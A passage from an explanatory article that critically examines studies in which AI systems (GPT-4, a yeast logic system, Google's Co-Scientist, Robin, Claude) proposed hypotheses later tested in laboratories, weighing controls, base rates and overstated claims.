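Abdel-Rehim and colleagues use the study to argue that hallucinations can help science. They define a hallucination as output that doesn't validly follow from the model's training text. They say a hallucinated reference or fact is unacceptable, but a hallucinated hypothesis can be acceptable because nobody has to believe it before testing it. Scientists have always started with claims that might be false, and an experiment tests a claim the same way whether it came from careful reasoning, a sudden idea or a language model's mistake. In the University of Cambridge's press release, King says language models can help scientists "explore new paths that we hadn't thought of before".

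A hypothesis's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, as the argument says, but that also applies to hypotheses chosen at random. Hallucinations are useful only if they are true often enough to justify testing them. If one in ten is true, a laboratory needs about ten experiments to find each true one, and if one in 1,000 is true, it needs about 1,000. When true hypotheses are that rare, most of those that pass a single test will also be false positives, as in the earlier example of 100 hypotheses. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues say that more novel hypotheses to test improve the chances of discovery, but this helps only if laboratories can test them all or have a good way to choose which to test.

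The drug study also doesn't show that its successes were hallucinations. Earlier papers gave some support to three of the six pairs with positive scores, so GPT-4 could have proposed those by combining facts it had learned correctly. The clearest hallucinations were in the explanations, where false facts do harm. Researchers could test the argument by having pharmacologists check the facts in a few hundred proposals, then screening random samples of those with correct explanations and those with false ones. If the two groups did equally well, hallucinated reasoning would at least not be reducing the success rate.

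### Hypotheses about yeast

The language model had a smaller role in the second study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). The hypotheses came from logic and statistics, and GPT-4o designed the experiments to test them.

The system started with a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast, such as which strains tolerate which chemicals and which genes take part in which reactions. A method called inductive logic programming searched these facts for patterns that many strains share and wrote each pattern as a rule. One rule, for example, picks out strains unusually sensitive to 0.1 molar lithium. The search produced 735 rules, and 390 of them matched distinct groups of strains in an earlier dataset of amino acid levels in 4,678 strains, each missing a different gene.

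A regression then estimated how strongly each rule was associated with the level of each amino acid. Strains that matched the lithium rule tended to contain less arginine. This association may not be causal, since a missing gene could lower arginine and separately make the cell sensitive to lithium. The system turned it into a testable causal hypothesis that adding arginine will make yeast more resistant to lithium. In total, it generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

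For the hypotheses chosen for testing, GPT-4o wrote several experimental plans. A second copy picked the best, and a third converted it into instructions for the laboratory's machines. Robots prepared the cultures and grew the yeast for 20 hours, and instruments measured its growth and the chemicals inside the cells. People checked the plans for safety, prepared the chemicals and sometimes moved plates between machines. The paper states that the process is not fully automated, although the university's news article on the study, by Wik (2026), is titled *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*.

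Each experiment compared yeast with and without a harmful chemical, or stressor, and with different amounts of the added nutrient. In simplified form, the team fitted the equation

log A = β₀ + β₁S + β₂N + β₃SN

where A is the amount of growth, S is 1 if the stressor is present and 0 if not, and N is the concentration of the nutrient. The coefficient β₃ shows whether the nutrient changes the effect of the stressor. Suppose the stressor alone reduces growth to 50% of normal and the nutrient alone reduces it to 90%. If they act independently, growth with both will be 90% of 50%, or 45%, and β₃ will be zero. This is the same assumption that the Bliss score makes, so the yeast experiments held interactions to a stricter standard than the drug screen did.

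The system also chose a negative control for each hypothesis, usually an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the stressor. This was better than asking GPT-4 for controls, because it followed a fixed rule and tested whether the effect was specific to the chosen nutrient.

### Which yeast hypotheses held

The team tested seven hypotheses from the original set. They used data from one of these experiments to form an eighth, about aminoadipate (a compound related to amino acids), and tested it in a new experiment. They checked the ninth against existing data. The table shows how far growth under stress differed from the growth expected from the separate effects of the nutrient and stressor (mM is millimolar, a unit of concentration).

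| Nutrient and stressor | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Effect of the control nutrient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | −19.0% per mM | Alanine, −31.6% at 5 mM |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | −4.6% per mM | Alanine, +45.5% at 10 mM |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | +9.5% per mM | Alanine, +486% at 10 mM |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | −4.3% per mM | Leucine, −36.9% at 10 mM |
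| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | +8.9% per mM | Valine, +22.5% at 10 mM |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little effect | Alanine, −15.9% at 5 mM |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect | Alanine, −38.6% at 20 mM |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | +7% per mM | Proline, no clear effect |
| Proline, formic acid (existing data) | Lower | No clear effect | None |

Three of the nine predictions about resistance were correct, three were contradicted by an effect in the opposite direction, and three were tested without showing a clear effect. Among the original seven predictions, five nutrients had a significant effect, but only two in the predicted direction. Guessing the direction would do about as well, although seven experiments are too few to estimate a success rate.

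In all seven of the first experiments, the control nutrient also had a statistically significant effect on growth. The team grew the yeast in a medium without amino acids, so adding almost any of them may change how the cells cope with stress. A significant result for the chosen nutrient is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis unless it clearly differs from the control's. For example, if glutamine's effect compounds with each extra unit, as the equation assumes, it reduced resistance to acetic acid by about 36% at 10 mM, almost the same as leucine's 36.9%.

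The result for arginine and caffeine is stronger. On the same assumption, 5 mM of arginine would reduce growth by about 65% beyond the separate effects, roughly twice the reduction from alanine. The result for glutamate and spermine is also fairly specific, because alanine had the opposite effect.

Each hypothesis also proposed a mechanism, in which the added nutrient would build up inside the cells and so change their resistance. Unlike the drug study, these experiments measured the intermediate step. Arginine built up in the caffeine experiment, so that hypothesis passed both parts of the test. In the spermine experiment, adding glutamate reduced resistance as predicted, but glutamate did not build up in the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cells may have converted it into another substance that reduced resistance. For aminoadipate, their summary table records a fall inside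 the cells instead of the predicted rise. The measurements therefore did not support the proposed mechanism for two of the three correct predictions about resistance.

The aminoadipate test is a good example of how to follow up an unexpected result. Glutamate had raised resistance to formic acid when the system predicted the opposite, so the team used regression to find which substances inside the cells were associated with better growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The team tested it on new cultures, where the hypothesis could fail, and it partly protected the yeast. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and the team warns that this may have distorted the measurement. If each alone already stops most of the growth it can, adding the second does less extra damage than the equation predicts, which can look like protection.

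The system records failed hypotheses as well as successful ones, which many automated pipelines don't do. This record soon helped the team avoid an unnecessary experiment. The system proposed that proline would lower resistance to formic acid, but proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate experiment, and the stored results showed no such effect.

The nine were also a tiny share of the 1,933 hypotheses, and they were unrepresentative because the system prioritized those with the strongest associations. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes an earlier system that chose whichever experiment was most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. That approach can eliminate false hypotheses faster, but it works only when one result bears on many hypotheses.

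These results provide little evidence about language models as a source of hypotheses, because GPT-4o didn't propose any of the nine. It did suggest possible mechanisms, but the team made little use of them. In trials with hypotheses involving several conditions at once, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ordinary rule-based software could have replaced them in some steps, though it would have taken longer to build. The laboratory could compare the logic system with a language model working alone by testing nutrient and stressor pairs from each, along with randomly chosen pairs, using the same controls.

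## Biomedicine: multi-agent systems whose proposals went to the laboratory

In the breast cancer study, GPT-4 proposed a few drug pairs at a time and the laboratory tested nearly all of them. Newer systems generate far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, so they also rank them, and scientists choose from the top of the list. *Nature* published papers on two such systems in May 2026: Google's Co-Scientist, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Co-Scientist's answer about phage tails matched a finding the scientists already had, but the system also made proposals whose results nobody knew yet. Four of the eight single drugs tested against leukaemia slowed the growth of the cancer cells. Tests in miniature livers grown in the laboratory supported two of Co-Scientist's three suggested targets for liver fibrosis.

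### Co-Scientist's six agents

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, with any limits on methods or cost, and can attach papers. A supervisor program then divides the work among six kinds of agent, each a copy of the language model Gemini 2.0 with its own instructions:

- The Generation agent searches for papers and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
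- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and match close rivals.
- The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, correcting or simplifying the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.
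- The Meta-review agent looks for problems that keep coming up and adds advice to the other agents' instructions.

Suppose the goal is to find a drug for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Some drugs can't pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews catch this problem in a proposed drug, the Meta-review agent can add an instruction to the Reflection agent's prompt to check for it every time. This does not change Gemini itself.

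The Reflection agent starts with a quick review from memory and then searches the literature. It also breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them separately. The choir hypothesis, for example, assumes that rehearsals make bedtimes more regular and that regular bedtimes reduce waking. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the system's computation goes into such checks, which can use databases of drugs and proteins as well as the web.

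The developers tested Co-Scientist's Reflection agent on ideas that were already in print and so deserved low novelty scores. The average score it gave them fell from 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool to 2.38 with one. However, Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can still miss earlier work behind a paywall.

Search did much less to help the agent distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The developers tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The agent scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 64.3% of the time without search and 65.1% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer model might do better. But a reviewer that makes this many errors on questions with known answers is unlikely to be reliable on open questions.

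### A tournament judged by a language model

In each match of the tournament, the Ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. Leading hypotheses go through a simulated multi-turn debate about novelty, correctness and testability, while lower-ranked ones get a single comparison. The agent turns the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200.

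In the standard Elo system, the ratings R_A and R_B give the probability E that A will beat B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K(S − E)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose K is 32 and a new hypothesis, rated 1,200, is compared with one rated 1,400. Its probability of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while its opponent falls to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, to 1,192, because it was expected to lose.

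The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1,200 even if every hypothesis in the tournament is false. A high rating means only that the Ranking agent preferred a hypothesis to its rivals. It isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true, and ratings from separate tournaments are not directly comparable.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature*, reports ratings for 203 research goals. The developers divided each run into ten periods and found that hypotheses from later periods had higher ratings. That is good evidence that the system gets better at winning its own tournament. Later hypotheses often build on earlier winners, and the Meta-review agent passes on criticisms from previous debates. Some of those criticisms correct real mistakes, but the same process could also lead the system to write in a way that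 its judge rates highly.

Revision by the Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%. The questions have fixed answers, so persuasive writing alone would not have raised the score. This is some evidence that revision corrects errors, though the gain is modest and an exam answer is easier to check than a proposal for a new treatment.

Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary Gemini and OpenAI models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced each answer. Co-Scientist had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Its average rank was 2.36, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random ranking would average 2.5, so with only 11 goals, this average rank is consistent with no preference for Co-Scientist.

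In another comparison, seven experts gave their best guesses for 15 goals, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook those guesses in Elo rating. However, a language model judged the comparisons, and Bao and colleagues found that such judges favour AI-written hypotheses, so this result can't establish that Co-Scientist beat the experts.

### Five leukaemia drugs with earlier evidence

Laboratory tests don't depend on what a judge prefers. Google's team asked Co-Scientist to find new uses for existing drugs (drug repurposing) from 78,200 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. The team then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer.

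Cancer specialists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drugs. They favoured drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment, and that already had some preclinical support (evidence from work before trials in patients). The laboratory tested the five on leukaemia cells. The study as a whole used four leukaemia cell lines (MOLM-13, KG-1a, HL-60 and NOMO-1) and, for comparison, one line of non-leukaemic blood cells (TK6).

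Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the cells' viability, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was especially potent. Its IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, was as low as 2 nanomolar in the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, and much higher in TK6.

The statins cerivastatin and pravastatin lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, but only cerivastatin worked here, possibly because pravastatin does not easily enter most cells outside the liver. A hypothesis that names only the enzyme is therefore too vague to predict which statin will work. Cerivastatin would be difficult to repurpose because its maker withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

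A phase II trial had already tested binimetinib in patients whose RAS-mutant leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and the drug showed limited benefit on its own. Co-Scientist's newer suggestion was to use it as part of patients' first treatment, without genetic testing to select them. The experiment confirmed that binimetinib can stop leukaemia cells growing in a dish, but did not test that suggestion.

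The study compared leukaemic with non-leukaemic cells, but tested no drugs chosen at random or by specialists working without Co-Scientist, so it doesn't show how often comparable drugs would have slowed the cells. Three successes out of five are hard to interpret without that rate, because many drugs that interfere with cell growth will harm cancer cells at some concentration. If one in five comparable drugs would have slowed the cells, at least three of five would succeed by luck only about 6% of the time. If half would have done so, the figure is 50%.

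### Three drugs proposed as new

For a stricter test of novelty, the team asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. It produced a ranked list without expert feedback, and specialists then reviewed the list and selected nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6.

Only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. The results varied widely between cell lines.

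| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6, nanomolar | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (non-leukaemic) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times less sensitive |

The paper emphasises the 18-fold difference in KG-1a. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the non-leukaemic TK6 cells, so a dose strong enough to stop them would probably harm TK6 more. The developers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but they formed it after seeing these results. A fair test would use other stem-like lines and more than one type of healthy cell.

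The reported failures of nanvuranlat and leflunomide were in MOLM-13 cells. KIRA6 was also weakest in that line, where its IC50 was 175 times as high as in KG-1a. The two failures therefore don't show that nanvuranlat and leflunomide would fail in every form of the disease.

Co-Scientist's own review rated the KIRA6 hypothesis as moderately novel, noting that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. A figure caption in the paper, however, calls KIRA6 "completely novel". KIRA6 is a research compound rather than an approved medicine, so it lacks the known safety record in patients that is the main practical advantage of drug repurposing.

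Across both sets, four of the eight drugs worked in at least one leukaemia cell line. Another caption reads "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified", but the paper's results contradict this.

### Combinations of leukaemia drugs

The team also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, in MOLM-13 and KG-1a cells. One combined selinexor with the experimental drug JNJ-64619178, and another combined JQ1, olaparib and MSA2.

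For the pair, the team used the combination index, which compares the doses that drugs need together with the doses they need alone:

CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses in the combination, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each drug that would have the same effect alone. A value below 1 indicates synergy. Suppose it takes 10 nanomolar of one drug or 20 of the other to stop half the cells, but 3 and 4 nanomolar are enough together. The index is 3/10 + 4/20, or 0.5, so the combination takes about half the dose that would be needed without synergy.

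Most results in MOLM-13 were synergistic. Results in KG-1a were a mix of synergy and antagonism, which the team attributes to that line's resistance to chemotherapy. The paper reports both Bliss and HSA scores for the three-drug combination, which makes its evidence of synergy stronger than the HSA scores in the breast cancer study. However, a combination that is synergistic in one cell line and antagonistic in another has not been shown to treat leukaemia in general.

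Several of these drugs were already cancer treatments or experimental cancer drugs, so Co-Scientist's choices may have worked simply because the drugs were potent. As with the breast cancer pairs, a shuffled set of the same drugs would be a useful comparison.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study did include targets chosen by a person. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for drugs that reduce scarring of the liver. They grew organoids, tiny liver-like structures, from human stem cells and used TGFβ, a signalling protein, to make them produce scar tissue. They measured the scarring with a fluorescent label on the collagen-producing cells, and counted cells to check whether a drug was toxic.

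The team asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in these changes. For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the paper's authors, read the literature and chose two other targets. The team tested at least one drug for each target.

| Target | Who suggested it | Drugs tested | Result |
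|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Reduced fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three reduced fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction |

Vorinostat worked at 1 micromolar and the BRD4 drugs at 1 or 2 micromolar, without significant toxicity. Three drugs that the team already knew could reduce fibrosis also worked, which shows that tests on the organoids could detect an effective treatment.

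Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, but five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If exactly two of the five were going to work and chance decided who suggested which, Co-Scientist would have suggested both 30% of the time. The comparison also included only one scientist, and Co-Scientist's best-supported target had three drugs while each of Peltz's had one.

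Peltz had chosen EZH2 partly because blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The treatment's failure in the organoids could mean that the mouse results don't apply to people, or that the organoids lack something the treatment needs. It is also uncertain whether the drugs that worked in the organoids would work in people. The team added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether they prevent scarring, whereas patients usually need treatment for scars they already have.

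The mechanism is also less certain than the effect. TGFβ changes how DNA is packed inside the cells, and vorinostat reduced these changes by 91%. Guan and colleagues conclude that these epigenomic changes play an important part in fibrosis, because all five types of effective drug reduced them. But three of those types act on other targets, and any drug that stops fibrosis might also prevent the changes, even if they are a result of the disease rather than a cause.

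These targets were also not entirely new. In the *New Scientist* article about Co-Scientist, an outside researcher objected that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. The study is therefore better evidence that Co-Scientist can pick useful candidates from the literature than that it can find new ideas.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Co-Scientist makes proposals, and people run the experiments and interpret the results. Robin also analyses laboratory data and uses them to suggest what to do next. Its agents Crow and Falcon search the literature, and a third agent, Finch, can analyse measurements of individual cells and of gene activity. Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both systems.

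FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells at the back of the eye normally swallows and digests worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells. Robin chose to look for drugs that might improve this process. Its candidates included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan, and KL001, a compound that affects cells' daily clock. Both improved the process in tests on human cells. Robin then suggested further studies of the mechanism, and these identified possible new drug targets.

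The hypothesis has two parts, like the choir hypothesis. A drug has to improve the clean-up, and better clean-up has to slow the loss of sight. Tests on cells can support the first part, but the second depends on what causes the disease in people. If poor clean-up is mainly a result of the damage, a drug could correct it without slowing the loss of sight.

As with fish oil, whether the ripasudil proposal was new depends on how widely one searches. Nature Asia reports that nobody had proposed the drug for this disease before. But ripasudil is a Rho kinase inhibitor, and researchers had already studied that class of drugs in connection with macular degeneration. The same is true of KIRA6, which was new to leukaemia although its target was not.

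### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. The scientists asked Claude to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents began with DNA sequences instead of a disease.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions using the model Claude Mythos 5. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins. They sent 19 reports to people for review.

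One report described a phage system that Anthropic named ART. It has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced DNA repeats. The array resembles those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CRISPR arrays store the RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. ART lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a set of different RNAs may direct the ART enzyme. Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the array into distinct short RNAs. In existing data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, a quarter of an hour after infection these short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA that came from the phage.

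A negative result in this test would have counted against the proposal, because an array that produces no RNA cannot supply RNA guides. But cells copy DNA into RNA for many reasons, so the positive result is weak evidence that the RNAs guide the enzyme. Constantin notes that the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs. Purifying the enzyme and checking whether it uses them would be a stronger test, as would deleting the array from a phage and measuring whether the phage still infects bacteria normally.

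Several biologists objected to the announcement for this reason. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange genes beside repeats is often the easy part. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who said that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". But Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

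Others questioned how much of the work was Claude's. Anthropic says people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do well at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Choosing to study reverse transcriptases was an expert decision, because scientists already knew that these enzymes often have interesting partners.

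Priority is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Recul adds that Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement implied.

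If Mestre's material had reached the model, that would be leakage, but nobody has shown that it did. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude could have found the array without having read about it. Their records show that an agent noticed the repeats while examining the DNA itself, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Earlier knowledge may still have influenced where the agents looked, and outsiders cannot settle the question while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

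The dispute affects who deserves credit and whether the finding was new, but not whether the repeats exist. If Mestre did find the same arrays separately, that would be another reason to think the pattern is real, but the function of ART would still be unknown.

### Who chose the experiments

People made important choices in all these studies. For the leukaemia combinations, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the request, and experts spent about three hours selecting candidates for the laboratory. Experts spent similar amounts of time on the liver and phage-tail studies. The experiments took far longer, but these choices could still account for much of the success.

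Three of the five leukaemia drugs that specialists chose from Co-Scientist's 30 slowed the cells, but this published result doesn't show how much the specialists' selection helped. If 6 of the 30 would have slowed the cells, five chosen at random would include one success on average, so the specialists would have tripled the success rate. If 18 would have, a random five would include three successes on average, and the specialists would have added nothing.

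To separate the specialists' contribution from Co-Scientist's, the team could test five random drugs from Co-Scientist's list alongside the five the specialists chose. Testing five random drugs from the full set of 2,300 as well would show how much the list helped. Larger groups would be better, and the experiments are cheap by the standards of drug development.

Expert selection does not always help. In the psychology study, raters judged hypotheses picked by experienced psychologists to be no more novel than a random sample from the same system. Peltz's own targets failed in the liver organoids. But specialists can reject proposals that are dangerous, impractical or already familiar, and laboratory success rates don't measure that benefit.

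The table compares these studies with the two from King's group.

| Study | Who chose what to test | Number tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 16 drug pairs | 8 scored above zero, none reached the usual threshold for synergy | Control pairs chosen by GPT-4 |
| Yeast, logic system | The system, by strength of association | 9 hypotheses | 3 correct predictions about resistance | Control nutrients in 8 of the 9 |
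| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | Specialists, from Co-Scientist's top 30 | 5 drugs | 3 slowed leukaemia cells | Non-leukaemic cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs proposed as new | Specialists, from Co-Scientist's list | 3 drugs | 1 slowed leukaemia cells | Non-leukaemic cells |
| Leukaemia, combinations | Experts, from Co-Scientist's proposals | 7 combinations | Mostly synergy in one line, mixed results in another | The same drugs' expected separate effects |
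| Liver fibrosis | Experts, from Co-Scientist's proposals | 3 targets | 2 reduced fibrosis | 2 targets chosen by a scientist |
| ART | Anthropic's scientists, after the agents' reports | 1 system | Array produces RNA, function unknown | Known systems with similar features |

The success rates in the table are not comparable. Slowing cancer cells with a drug is easier than showing that two drugs are synergistic, and the yeast experiments required the system to predict the direction of an effect. A system could therefore have a lower success rate because it made bolder predictions.

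The developers of each system, or scientists working with them, ran all the tests in the table. Google's team repeated its leukaemia experiments three times and reports that every repeat succeeded. Replication by a separate laboratory would be stronger evidence, especially for KIRA6 in KG-1a cells, where the case for a selective effect depends on one cell line.

### From cells to patients

A drug that works in a dish can fail in the body because it never reaches the diseased cells, breaks down too quickly or harms other organs. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver fibrosis looked promising before clinical trials and then proved unsafe or ineffective. Vorinostat has an advantage because doctors already use it against cancer and know its side effects. But risks acceptable for a cancer patient may be too great for someone who needs years of treatment for a scarred liver.

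The case of binimetinib shows how hard it is to turn a laboratory result into a useful clinical hypothesis. Co-Scientist first proposed the drug for previously untreated patients, avoiding the group in which the phase II trial had found limited benefit. When the team later asked for a detailed clinical analysis, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments. The stated reason was that the body breaks binimetinib down by a route that avoids some dangerous interactions with antifungal drugs.

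That could make binimetinib safer for these patients, but it doesn't make the drug more effective. According to the paper, the analysis "successfully identified" a clinical niche, although nobody had tested the recommendation. The earlier trial is a reason for doubt because its patients had also had many treatments, although it included only those with RAS mutations. A new trial would have to test whether patients who receive binimetinib live longer or have fewer serious complications than similar patients who receive standard care.
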